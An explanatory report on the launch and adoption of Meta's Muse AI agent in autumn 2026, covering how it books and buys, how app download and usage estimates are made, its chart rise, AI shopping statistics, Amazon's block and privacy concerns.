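# Adoption of Meta's Muse after its September 2026 launch

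## What Muse is and how the use of an app is measured

Muse is a personal AI agent that Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. An AI agent is software that answers questions and also carries out tasks through a person's accounts, websites and apps. For example, it can suggest a restaurant, as a chatbot can, and then book a table and add the dinner to the person's calendar. Agents already existed, and one, OpenClaw, had gone viral. But according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted one that people could set up without technical experience.

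Ten days after its launch, Muse reached first place on Apple's US chart of free iPhone apps, and in October it passed 10 million downloads. Neither fact shows how many people use it. A download counts even if the person tries Muse for five minutes and never returns. Interpreting the adoption figures requires knowing roughly what Muse does, what each figure counts and who counted it.

### From a request to a paid booking

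In Muse's launch week, PhocusWire, a travel industry news site, sent it an ordinary chat message asking for every nonstop flight from Atlanta to London. What Muse can do with such a request depends on which accounts the user has linked. With access to a calendar, it can check which dates are free before it looks for flights. Each link to an outside service is called a Connector, and Engadget's examples include Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Spotify and Apple Health.

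Users decide what each Connector allows Muse to do. They can let Muse read their email but not send any, according to Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026). They can also limit a permission to one transaction or a set period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). If a service has no ready-made Connector but publishes an API (an interface that lets one program query another), Muse can set up the link itself.

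The Connector for flights comes from Duffel, a British company that gives other firms' software access to airline booking systems. Duffel says it covers more than 500 airlines, with live fares. Muse can also look at airlines' own websites, and PhocusWire's search used both. A traveller who prefers to book directly with the airline can have Muse use the airline's site in a browser, and step in when the site requires a login.

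Muse does this work on a virtual machine that Meta provides for each user, not on the user's phone. A virtual machine is a computer that exists as software in a data centre and keeps its contents separate from those of other machines there. It holds the agent, its browser and the user's data, and it keeps running after the user closes the app. Passwords and card details are in a separate store, so that Muse can use them without reading them. A second program on the machine, which Meta calls Sentinel, inspects everything Muse tries to send to the internet. Sentinel allows an action if an existing permission covers it, and otherwise blocks it or prompts the user to decide.

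This arrangement protects users from each other better than it protects them from Meta. Company policy forbids looking inside a user's machine, but Meta vice president David Singleton told Wired that doing so is technically possible, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Meta has promised an encrypted version that would also prevent the company from looking inside.

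Muse must get the user's approval before it buys anything. Once the traveller confirms the flight, Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, generates a single-use card number and gives it to the airline, which never sees the real card. Duffel issues the ticket under its own travel agency and handles later changes and cancellations. Users who don't want an agent to pay can take over the screen and enter their card details themselves. Muse takes smaller steps without asking. Meta executives told Axios that people who must approve every trivial action start to approve without thinking.

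Most of this description comes from Meta and from Duffel, which has an interest in the product. Early tests by outsiders went less smoothly. In *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help*, reporters for the payments news site PYMNTS asked Muse to reorder toilet paper on Amazon, order a pizza from Domino's and book a table through the reservation service Resy. Muse struggled with all three errands, and each took a lot of time and account access. Some of the difficulty comes from the other companies. Amazon has refused Muse access to its website, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), and Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. ABC News also collected favorable reports from social media, including one from a user whose internet bill Muse had negotiated down. These posts show that Muse can do such things but not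 how often it does, because people rarely post about failed errands.

Installing Muse takes a minute, but getting something useful out of it may require giving Meta access to an inbox, a calendar and a means of payment. Several of the experts in these reports distrust Meta's record on privacy. A fair number of people will probably install the app but stop before they get that far, and a download count includes them.

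### The app, the model and Meta AI

Muse runs on Meta's AI model Muse Spark. The model interprets requests and decides on the next step, while the app provides a chat window, a virtual machine and a set of Connectors. Meta released version 1.3 of the model on 2 September, six days before the app, with improvements in coding and multi-step agent work, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

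Meta also released the model, Muse Spark, as the basis of its older assistant, Meta AI, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. Meta AI mainly answers questions, while Muse can work independently on a complex task. Someone who asks Meta AI a question every morning uses Muse Spark daily but may never have opened Muse. A usage figure for Meta AI or Muse Spark therefore does not measure use of Muse.

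### Launch terms

Meta opened Muse to people in the United States. Users had to be at least 18, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). They could use Muse through iPhone and Android apps, on muse.ai or by messaging it in WhatsApp.

Use is free up to 100 million tokens a week. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. SiliconANGLE equates a token with four characters, which makes the weekly allowance 400 million characters, or roughly 70 million English words. Nobody types that much, but an agent uses far more tokens than its user types, because the model has to read the pages it visits, often together with a record of what it has done so far. If a flight search takes 50 steps and the model reads 20,000 tokens at each one, the search uses a million tokens.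 The free allowance would then cover a hundred such searches a week, if Meta counts everything the model reads.

Muse has a free tier and two paid plans, which cost $20 and $100 a month in the iPhone app and $16 and $80 on the web. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users. Muse has no advertising, though Meta is considering ways to earn money from commerce. Because Muse is free to try, a download shows curiosity but is only weak evidence of demand.

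### Downloads, chart places and users

A download is one installation of an app. The total since launch never falls, even when people delete the app. A top free chart ranks the free apps in one country's app store, and Apple and Google each have their own. Apple does not publish its formula, but the ranking follows recent installations rather than the number of people who already have an app.

Daily active users are the number of different people who open an app on a given day, and weekly active users are the number who open it at least once in a week. The retention rate is the share of new users who return after a set time. If 100 people install an app on a Monday and 15 of them open it the following Monday, its seven-day retention is 15%. Some analysts count only people who return on exactly that day, while others also count people who return later, which gives a higher rate for the same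 app.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A new app, Newcomer, gains 100,000 downloads a day for ten days. Everyone opens it on the day they install it, 30% open it on each of the next six days, and 15% open it on each day after that. On the tenth day it has 325,000 users, made up of 100,000 people who installed it that day, 180,000 who installed it in the previous six days and 45,000 who installed it in the first three. Veteran, a messaging app that almost everybody already has, gains only 60,000 downloads that day.

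| On the tenth day | Newcomer | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads that day | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Place on the top free chart | 1 | 2 |
| Downloads since launch | 1 million | 150 million |
| Daily active users | 325,000 | 40 million |

Newcomer leads the chart, although it has less than one hundredth as many daily users as Veteran. Veteran's success lowers its rank because few people are left who might install it.

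The choice of measure also matters for a single app. On its tenth day, Newcomer has at least 790,000 weekly users. These are the 700,000 people who installed it in the past seven days, plus 90,000 who installed it earlier and came back on the first day of that week. Its publisher could truthfully announce a million downloads, 790,000 weekly users or 325,000 daily users, and a headline writer might call any of the three "users".

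If Newcomer's downloads drop to 20,000 on the eleventh day, it falls far down the chart, but its daily users fall only to 260,000, because most of the people opening it that day had installed it earlier. A fall down the chart means that fewer new users are arriving, not that existing users are leaving.

### How outside firms make their estimates

Meta knows how many people use Muse and can choose which numbers to publish, and when. Most other figures come from market research firms such as Sensor Tower and Apptopia, which estimate the downloads and use of other companies' apps. These firms can't see Apple's records, so they combine several partial sources: exact figures from developers who agree to share them, public information from the app stores, and panels of people who let software record which apps they open. The firms keep their exact methods secret.

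A firm can use the apps it has exact figures for to estimate how many downloads an app gets at each place on the chart. Downloads usually fall steeply from the top, roughly along the curve d = a / r^b, where d is the day's downloads, r is the rank, and a and b are numbers that the firm fits to its data. Suppose the app in 10th place had 40,000 downloads yesterday and the app in 100th place had 5,000. Downloads fell by a factor of 8 while the rank number rose by a factor of 10, so 10^b = 8 and b is about 0.9. That makes a equal to 320,000, and the firm would estimate that an app in 50th place had about 9,400 downloads.

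The method is least reliable for the app ranked first. The curve assigns 320,000 downloads to whichever app is there, but the true number might be 200,000 or a million, since first place shows only that the app is ahead of the second. When one app is far ahead of the rest, the firm has to rely on its other evidence.

Estimates of use and retention depend mainly on panels. If 200 people in a panel of 100,000 opened Muse yesterday, that is 0.2% of the panel, which would scale up to 500,000 daily users in a country with 250 million smartphone owners. Chance alone gives that estimate a margin of error of about 14%, or a range of 430,000 to 570,000. Retention estimates are even less certain, because they rest on the few panel members who installed the app in a particular week.

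A larger panel reduces that error but doesn't correct for differences between people who join and people who don't. People who let a research firm record their phone use are probably less concerned about privacy than most, and probably more willing to give an AI agent access to their email. If so, panels will tend to overstate the use of Muse, even when the same firm's estimates for a game or a weather app are about right.

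### What app figures miss

Other errors make the estimates too low. When somebody messages Muse inside WhatsApp, a panel that records which apps people open counts a WhatsApp session. Phone-app figures also leave out use of muse.ai in a browser and of the Mac version. In late September Meta announced that people would also be able to use Muse through its smart glasses and the Muse Charm, a keychain-size device for talking to the agent without a phone. Adding up separate estimates for each channel would not solve the problem, because a person who uses Muse in three places would be counted three times, and only Meta can match up the records. Estimates of spending inside the iPhone app similarly leave out customers who pay for the cheaper plans on the web.

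Counting active users also works poorly for an agent. The usual measures count people who open the app, which suits a social network or a game. Muse is supposed to keep working while the app is closed, so a user who has it watch fares for two weeks may get good service without opening it once. A request for approval can also bring people back into the app when they did not want to open it. Daily figures may therefore understate Muse's value to some people and overstate it for others. Weekly users are probably a fairer measure for a product that people use when they have an errand.

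## From launch to first place on the App Store, 8 to 18 September

Two days after the launch, reporters were describing the launch as slow, and the numbers available then supported that description. On Friday 18 September, Muse passed ChatGPT to take first place on Apple's US chart.

### Zuckerberg's two presentations

Before the launch, Zuckerberg described the agent in a 6,500-word manifesto as a key next step for Meta, Axios reported. On 8 September he called Muse a "personal agent" that understands a user's habits and goals, according to a CNET report quoted in APH Networks' *Meta’s New AI Agent Wants to Get Personal With You*. People in the US could install the app the same day. Meta showed a chat window that looks like a text message thread. Users can name their agent, create an avatar for it and choose how it writes to them.

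A second presentation followed on 23 September at Connect, Meta's annual developer event. The Week's *Muse* (2026) has a photograph of Zuckerberg revealing the Muse Charm there. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), from the technology newsletter Platformer, reports that on stage he called Muse "the centerpiece of our vision", promised that users would soon be able to talk to it aloud, and said that "millions" had tried it.

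Muse reached first place ten days after its announcement and release on 8 September. It had been there for five days by the time of the speech at Connect, so the speech did not contribute to its rise.

### 83,000 downloads in two days

Sensor Tower made the first outside estimate of Muse's downloads, putting them at more than 83,000 on iOS in the US. *Meta's Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* (Sunil, 2026) reported the estimate on 11 September. It also cited TechCrunch for Muse's places on Apple's US chart, which were fourth on Wednesday 9 September and second on Thursday.

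The 83,000 downloads average about 41,000 a day over two days. The true pace was probably a bit higher, because Meta published its announcement at noon in California. If the estimate runs to the end of Wednesday, it covers only a day and a half, and the average would be about 55,000.

Second place after two days may not sound slow. The reports called it slow because they compared Muse with the early days of other well-known apps:

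| App | US downloads | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Threads | 4.3 million | Launch day |
| Meta AI | 108,000 | Launch day |
| ChatGPT | More than 500,000 | Less than a week |
| Muse (iOS only) | 83,000 | About two days |

Muse grew more slowly at launch than Threads, Meta AI or ChatGPT. Threads, Meta's text-based social network from 2023, gained about a hundred times as many US users on its launch day as Muse averaged per day over its first two days. Meta AI gained at least twice as many as Muse. ChatGPT gained more than 70,000 downloads a day, since it reached 500,000 in at most a week.

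Muse did even worse on Android, where it ranked 338th in Google Play's Productivity category. Sensor Tower had no Android estimate yet, but an app ranked that low has few downloads, so leaving Android out probably made little difference to the total at this stage.

Threads is a very demanding benchmark. 财联社's *Muse持续“霸榜”，上线头40天美国下载量超1000万* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news service, points out that Meta built Threads on Instagram's existing network of accounts and connections. People also had a reason to join Threads on the first day, because their friends were joining. An agent that books restaurants is just as useful to someone who installs it two weeks later, whether or not their friends have it.

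The 108,000 downloads counted for Meta AI understate its first-day audience, because Meta created the app in 2025 by renaming an existing one, Meta View. Appfigures' *Meta Finally Joined the AI Race, Taking on ChatGPT and Grok* (2025) estimates that Meta View already had 2.5 million downloads, and its users could start using Meta AI without downloading anything new. If anything, including them would make Muse's first two days look weaker by comparison.

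TechCrunch also suggested that the timing may have hurt Muse. A few days before the launch, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle a lawsuit by several states over alleged harm to consumers from its social media platforms. It then asked people for access to their email and bank accounts. This may well have put some people off, but downloads were growing quickly a week later, when the settlement was still recent, so it can't have been a very strong deterrent for the public as a whole.

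### Two estimates of the first week

Downloads soon accelerated, though estimates differ on how much. By one estimate, Muse had more than 902,000 downloads in its first six days, compared with 773,000 for the Meta AI app in the same period after its launch. To reach that total from 83,000 after two days, Muse would have needed about 205,000 downloads a day over the next four, about five times its earlier pace.

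On 15 September, however, the technology publication The Information reported a pace of 50,000 to 100,000 a day. Six days at that pace would give 300,000 to 600,000, and even the higher figure is a third below 902,000.

The two estimates may measure different things. The Information later reported that more than 500,000 people had used Muse in its first week, as Platformer noted. That fits its earlier range of 50,000 to 100,000 a day, which comes to between 350,000 and 700,000 over seven days. If The Information was tracking people who started using Muse, and the higher estimate counts installations, both could be about right. In that case, a large minority of those who installed the app in the first week never used it. Both may also be estimates of downloads, with one of them wrong.

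The comparison with Meta AI probably understates how well Muse did. Appfigures estimated 788,000 downloads for Meta AI in its first five days, across both app stores and nearly every country it tracks. The 773,000 figure for Meta AI is so close to this that it is probably a worldwide total too. Muse was available only in the US in its first days, so it seems to have had more downloads in one country than Meta AI had worldwide.

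Estimates like these can differ widely, even for a famous app. Appfigures gives ChatGPT 2.3 million downloads in its first five days, while Sunil reports more than 500,000 in less than a week. If the true number was close to 500,000, it was under a quarter of the Appfigures estimate. Geography doesn't explain the difference, because according to Sunil ChatGPT was available only in the US at the time. Perhaps Appfigures started counting later, such as when the app arrived on Android. The 17% gap between Muse and Meta AI is small by comparison and doesn't support a strong conclusion.

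### The Mac version and phone calls

Meta released a Mac version of Muse on 17 September, while downloads were rising and the day before the app reached first place. That month Meta also began a limited test in which Muse could phone US businesses on the user's behalf, for example to reserve a table or ask customer service a question.

There are several reasons to doubt that these features caused the rise from second place to first, although the timing suggests they did.

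The Mac version cannot have raised Muse's rank directly. People download it from the web, so it does not count towards the App Store chart, as Hall (2026) points out in *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*. It may have helped indirectly, because someone who starts using Muse on a Mac might want the phone app to approve a purchase while away from the desk. But people had only about a day to hear of the Mac version, try it and install the iPhone app in large enough numbers to move the chart.

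Muse's calling feature reached too few people to matter much to the app's rise. Meta did not open it to all paying US subscribers until November, with plans starting at $20 a month, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*. Google already offered a similar feature on its Pixel phones. In the September test, people in a call centre made the calls, as Koebler (2026) reported on 22 September in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*. Koebler quotes a remark, apparently from inside Meta, that this could lead to coverage portraying the company's AI as "not good enough". The exact start of the test is unclear, so it may not have begun before Muse rose to first place.

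Muse downloads rose 73% on 16 September, the day Meta stepped up its advertising for the app, according to Sensor Tower data in *仅用22天：Meta Muse超越ChatGPT，成美国下载量破500万次最快AI应用* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This was the largest known jump in downloads. The Mac version came out the next day, so its release can't have caused the increase.

The Mac version could still have had a small effect on phone downloads, because news of a new feature reminds people that an app exists. Some of those who read about the Mac version on 17 September probably installed Muse on their phones. Measuring this effect would require daily downloads broken down by what led each person to the app, such as an advertisement, an article or a friend. Meta can see at least part of this for its own advertisements, but it has not published a breakdown for these days.

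### First place on the two stores

Hall reported on the morning of 18 September, California time, that Muse had risen to first place on Apple's US chart, with ChatGPT second. Hall took this as a sign that installations were still increasing after the launch. That seems right, because Muse ranked higher on its eleventh day than on its second, whereas an app losing its initial interest would have been falling by then.

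Other reports agree on the date. At the end of September, IT之家 reported that Muse was on its twelfth straight day in first place, which puts the start at 18 or 19 September. The larger American outlets began covering Muse's rise on 22 September. Herrera (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI is exploding in popularity*, wrote that Muse had displaced ChatGPT "in recent days". Revell (2026), in *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download*, and CBS News, in *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit, as AI commerce starts*, also reported that it was ahead of ChatGPT.

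Apple's chart shows that Muse was gaining more new installations than ChatGPT, but it is a poor guide to which company's agent more people were trying. Meta released Muse as a separate app, as SpaceXAI did with its Grok Bot, so everyone who wants it on their iPhone has to install it, apart from those who use it only in a browser or through WhatsApp. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead added agent features to apps that people already have. A ChatGPT user can try OpenAI's agent without downloading anything, so that use does not affect the chart.

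Muse seems to have reached first place on Google Play a little later, around 20 September. 财联社 reported on 21 October that Muse had led the store for the past 30 days, but that may just be the period that Sensor Tower looked at, in which case Muse could have reached the top somewhat earlier. Muse was fourth on the US App Store on its second day and second on its third, so the same article can't be correct that it had led that store since launch, apart from a brief interruption on 19 October. The article's date for Google Play is therefore best treated as approximate too.

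Muse rose further on Android than on the iPhone. On Android, it went from 338th in one category to first place in about ten days, while on Apple's chart it rose only from fourth to first after its second day.

Muse was also first on Apple's Canadian chart of free iPhone apps on 22 September, with ChatGPT second and Claude third, according to *Meta’s Muse Hits #1 in Canada, Outpaces ChatGPT’s Early Downloads* (Quintet, 2026). On 11 September, Sunil still described the app as open only to people in the US. Some totals from the second half of September may therefore include Canadian downloads.

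### Downloads per day

If the total had reached 2.5 million by 18 September, the eleventh day counting from 8 September, the estimates give the following daily rates:

| Period | Downloads in the period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First two days | 83,000 | 41,000 |
| First six days | 902,000 | 150,000 |
| Next five days | 1.6 million | 320,000 |

The last row is the difference between 2.5 million and 902,000, divided by five. On these numbers, the daily rate grew almost eightfold between the first two days and the days just before Muse took the lead. Even then, Muse's daily gain was only about 7% of what Threads gained in the US on its launch day.

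The table's rows don't all cover the same phones and countries. The 83,000 covers only iOS in the US. It is less clear which stores the 902,000 and the 2.5 million include. If they include Android, some of the apparent growth comes from adding a second store, and the iPhone downloads that determine Apple's chart grew more slowly than the table suggests. Android's share was probably small in the first days, when Muse ranked low on Google Play, but it must have been much larger when Muse was approaching first place there.

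By October, 10.2 million of Muse's 10.9 million downloads were from the US. Canada accounted for about 6%, too little to make much difference to the September figures.

The 2.5 million is the least certain of the three totals, but the jump on 16 September allows a rough check. If downloads continued at 205,000 a day on 14 and 15 September, then rose by 73% to about 355,000 a day from 16 to 18 September, the total on the evening of 18 September would be just under 2.4 million, which roughly agrees with the 2.5 million figure.

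Later data casts some doubt on the figure of 2.5 million downloads by 18 September. Sensor Tower estimates that Muse passed 5 million US downloads on 30 September. Starting from 2.5 million, it would have needed only about 208,000 downloads a day over those twelve days. The pace would then have dropped by a third just as Muse reached first place and stayed there. This is possible, since an app keeps first place as long as it gains more downloads than the app in second, and the jump of 16 September may have faded quickly. But the 2.5 million may also be too high, or include downloads that Sensor Tower's US estimate leaves out. If the total on 18 September was 2 million instead, the pace would have been about 220,000 a day in the five days up to first place and 250,000 a day in the twelve days after it.

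## The CBS report and the state of AI shopping in late September

On the evening of 22 September, Muse's fifth day in first place on Apple's chart, CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* presented the ranking as news about shopping. The rest of the headline says that AI commerce, in which an AI system searches, compares or pays on the buyer's behalf, is starting "to take off". The evidence for the app's success is better than the evidence for a change in how Americans buy things.

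### The evidence for a hit

CBS News cites Muse's chart position, ahead of ChatGPT, to support the claim about Muse, and retail analysts and IBM figures to support the claim about shopping. Neither the analysts nor IBM could know what people did with Muse after installing it.

Neil Saunders of the research firm GlobalData Retail, the main analyst quoted in the CBS report, saw the excitement about Muse as a sign that shopping through agents was accelerating. He expected more people to hand over tedious jobs such as comparing deals across websites. But his assessment was more cautious than the headline, saying "I wouldn't say it's a tipping point".

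Muse had gained roughly two to three million downloads in two weeks, so "hit" was a fair description of its installations. But the article's opening line also claims that many shoppers had decided the future looks like Muse. The app's chart position can't show that, because it doesn't record why people installed it. ABC News found users who had Muse cancel forgotten subscriptions or resolve unpaid parking tickets, and their downloads count the same as shoppers' downloads. *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg later put shopping at 25% of Muse's use, which would make it the most common activity.

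There was also very little data on purchases at the time. Forter, a company that checks online orders for fraud, can identify orders that come from AI agents. It first detected Muse in the week of 21 September, the same week as the CBS report. Agents placed slightly more than three times as many orders on Forter's network that week as a month earlier, according to its *Agentic BFCM* (2026). (BFCM stands for Black Friday and Cyber Monday, the sales days after Thanksgiving.) How much this growth matters depends on how small the number of orders was to begin with.

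### How much people buy through AI

Reports on AI shopping measure visits from AI tools, sales that AI influenced, or orders placed by agents, and the results differ widely. If someone asks ChatGPT which vacuum cleaner to buy, follows a link to a shop and pays there, an analyst could count this as a visit or an influenced sale. Forter would not count it as an agent's order, because the agent itself did not complete the purchase.

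The largest figures for AI shopping count sales that AI influenced. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* reports one such total. Adobe, whose analytics software tracks visits to US retail websites, put all US online spending that season at $257.8 billion, so Salesforce must be counting purchases worldwide, including those in which AI played only a small part. Salesforce sells AI agents to retailers, so it has an interest in defining AI's influence broadly.

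Visits are easier to count, because a website can usually tell which page a visitor came from. They have grown a great deal:

| Period | Counted by | Growth in visits from AI tools over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Black Friday 2025 | Adobe | More than 800% |
| Holiday season 2025 | Adobe | 693% |
| January to March 2026 | Emarketer | 393% |
| Black Friday 2026 | Adobe | 100% |

The Adobe figures come from *Agentic AI Turned a Corner on Black Friday* (Nawrocki, 2025), *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026), and *美国黑五消费* (Huxiu, 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. The figure from Emarketer, a market research firm, comes from *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Salesforce's estimate for late November 2026 is 67% for the US, lower than Adobe's, according to *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (The Agile Brand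 Guide, 2026).

The percentages are falling mostly because the base is larger, and the number of visitors added each year can still rise. If AI tools sent shops 1 million visitors on Black Friday 2024, growth of 800% would bring that to 9 million in 2025, an increase of 8 million. Growth of 100% would then bring it to 18 million in 2026, an increase of 9 million.

Even after this growth, AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis by the consulting firm Bain that Wahba cites. Adobe found in 2025 that visitors sent by AI assistants were 38% more likely than others to complete a purchase. If AI assistants sent a full 1% of visitors, and that difference still held, those visitors would make about 1.4% of purchases.

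Orders placed by agents are rarer still. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites *New York Times* reporting that the payments company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. Muse normally pays through Stripe's wallet, Link, so Stripe should see most of its purchases. Brian Stempeck, whose startup tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth disappointing. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, replied that the technology was three months old and that customers seemed to be coming back.

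Huxiu gives a higher share, 0.4% of online orders and 0.2% of their value, though it is unclear who counted them. These two figures don't fit Forter's finding that agents' orders averaged $218 during the holiday season, compared with $98 for direct purchases. At those averages, 0.4% of orders would account for about 0.9% of the value, not 0.2%. At least one of the two shares probably comes from a different set of shops. All of these estimates still put agents below 1% of online sales.

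The growth figures for agents' orders are less useful than they look. On Forter's network, agents placed 197 times as many orders in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. Shopify, which supplies the software behind many online shops, reported that agents sold only 3.3 times as much as on the previous Black Friday, but gave no dollar amount (Ehsan, 2026, *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*). The two companies are almost certainly counting different things. Shopify may include sales to people who came from an AI assistant and then paid for themselves, which were already common in 2025. Hardly any agents completed purchases on their own then, so even a modest number of orders in 2026 would be 197 times as many.

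Muse did become the largest of these agents, placing 53% of agents' orders on Forter's network in the week of Black Friday, followed by Grok with 19% and ChatGPT with 18%. HUMAN Security, a company that detects bots, attributed about 70% of agents' activity at retailers to Muse (Prior, 2026, *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic*). Both figures could be right, because Muse goes through a shop's pages one at a time and so probably generates more activity per order than an agent that sends its order directly to the shop.

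Muse also wasn't the only reason for the growth. Agents placed 16 times as many orders on Forter's network in late November as in the first week of September. Without Muse's 53% of those orders, the increase would still be about sevenfold, although some of that is ordinary holiday shopping. These numbers support Saunders' cautious view. AI commerce was growing quickly in September, and Muse became an important part of it, but two months later almost everyone still completed their purchases themselves.

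Huxiu suggests this might last because paying online already takes very little time, while deciding what to buy can take hours. AI can therefore save shoppers most of the work without handling payment. This argument is plausible for a laptop, where the research is the hard part, but weaker for a weekly grocery order, where there is little to decide and filling the basket is tedious.

### How Muse buys from a shop

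When someone asks Muse for running shoes under $100, it opens shops' websites in its browser, searches for a pair, puts it in the basket and fills in the delivery form. The user then approves the total, and Muse pays through Link, as it does for a flight. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that by October, Meta had asked Stripe to raise its limits for these purchases.

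Forter calls software that buys this way a scraper agent. ChatGPT's main shopping feature instead uses a protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging orders, through which the shop gives the agent direct access to its checkout. Google has its own protocol.

Buying through the protocol is tidier, but it only works at shops that have adopted it. Muse can try to buy from any shop with a website, which is probably a large part of why it overtook ChatGPT. Agents placed 15% of their orders through shops' ordinary pages in the week of 7 September and 80% in the week of Black Friday.

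The disadvantage is that shops can tell that Muse is a bot. Many use security software that blocks automated browsers, since criminals use them to test stolen cards or buy up scarce goods. Forter, which sells services for telling good orders from bad ones, advises shops to judge who is behind an order instead of blocking all automation, and to recognize agents that identify themselves with a digital signature. This advice suits Forter's business, but the problem is real.

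Muse therefore depends on other companies' willingness to give it access, even where it has no formal agreement with them. PayPal, Shopify, Stripe and Ticketmaster had given it access by 23 September, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026). Shopify is probably the most important for ordinary shopping because it serves a very large number of merchants, whose Black Friday sales came to $7.6 billion.

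However, access to shops doesn't guarantee customers. PYMNTS cites Instant Checkout, a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT, which OpenAI closed after signing up merchants.

The agents also make mistakes. In the autumn, Visa had 22 personal AI agents shop for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the TV had to work well for games. Muse's approval step protects users better from a wrong price than from a wrong product, since a person who approves a total may not check the specifications.

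### Amazon's block

The most important refusal came from Amazon. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported late on 20 September that Amazon had stopped Muse from shopping on its website. This was two days after Muse reached first place on Apple's chart and two days before the CBS report. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse, and Meta had refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Customers who tried to use Muse on Amazon saw a pop-up message that "unauthorized AI" violates the site's conditions of use.

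Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. Its terms already required AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Buying from a customer's account requires going beyond the public pages, so Muse could not do this on Amazon without violating those terms, even if it identified itself.

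These terms had been part of an earlier dispute. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser could log into customers' accounts and shop for them. Amazon complained that it couldn't tell Comet's activity from a human's. It obtained a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order, but a federal appeals court overturned it on 4 August 2026. The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under federal and Californian computer-crime laws, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026).

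A month and a half later, Amazon blocked Muse. After the appeals court's decision, a technical block was probably quicker and safer than asking another judge for an order. The pop-up suggests that Amazon could recognize Muse at least some of the time, which it said it could not do with Comet.

Amazon also has a commercial motive. Bishop places the block in a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. A person who shops through Muse doesn't see Amazon's advertisements or recommendations in the usual way. Amazon also has its own AI shopping assistant. Wahba cites a report by the consulting firm Kearney that says the assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, or 2% of Amazon's business. That averages about $130 million every four days, more than six times the value of the agents' orders that Stripe recorded over the four days from Black Friday to Cyber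 Monday. The comparison is loose, because Kearney counts sales that the assistant encouraged and Stripe counts orders that agents placed, but it shows why Amazon would rather have customers use its own assistant.

TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* reports that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, so the decision doesn't seem to be based on a flaw specific to Muse. The security concerns may still be sincere.

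The block stopped Muse's users from using it at the shop where many of them would have wanted to try it first. It had no visible effect on downloads, and Muse stayed in first place for the rest of September. The dispute may even have brought Muse some publicity.

### Privacy concerns and surveys of trust

Security specialists also raised concerns about Muse in September. Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant, wrote that he would not trust Meta with so much access to personal information. Patrick Wardle, who co-founded a nonprofit that works on the security of Apple devices, warned that malicious software on a user's computer could exploit Muse's access to take over the person's "digital life". He advised people not to install Muse.

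Zuckerberg's answer, ABC News reported, was the separate store for passwords and card details, which limits the damage if the model makes a mistake or a website tricks it. This doesn't fully address Wardle's concern, because an attacker who controls Muse might be able to misuse an account without learning the password. It also doesn't address Jarrow's concern about the company that runs the system. Meta promised not to share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, and it let users opt out of having them used for AI training. But Sataua notes that the company has a long history to overcome, including a record $5 billion penalty from the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. According to PYMNTS, some people inside Meta also worried before the launch about how Muse handles sensitive data.

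The public seems to share these doubts. The investment bank Oppenheimer asked 1,500 US consumers which companies' agents they would trust with their passwords. Google led with 30%, followed by Apple with 23%, ChatGPT with 16% and Meta with 8%. Most respondents (58%) would not give their passwords to any agent. The answers add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently name several companies. Meta's 8% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is too small to explain its distance from the others.

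Other surveys asked about trusting AI with payments. In an October survey for Visa, the polling firm Morning Consult found that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle transactions for them. In a *Vogue Business* survey about fashion and beauty, only 31% would let an agent shop for them even if it knew their taste, and 72% would not share their card details. That leaves at most 28% who would, which is close to the 23% in Visa's survey, although the questions differ.

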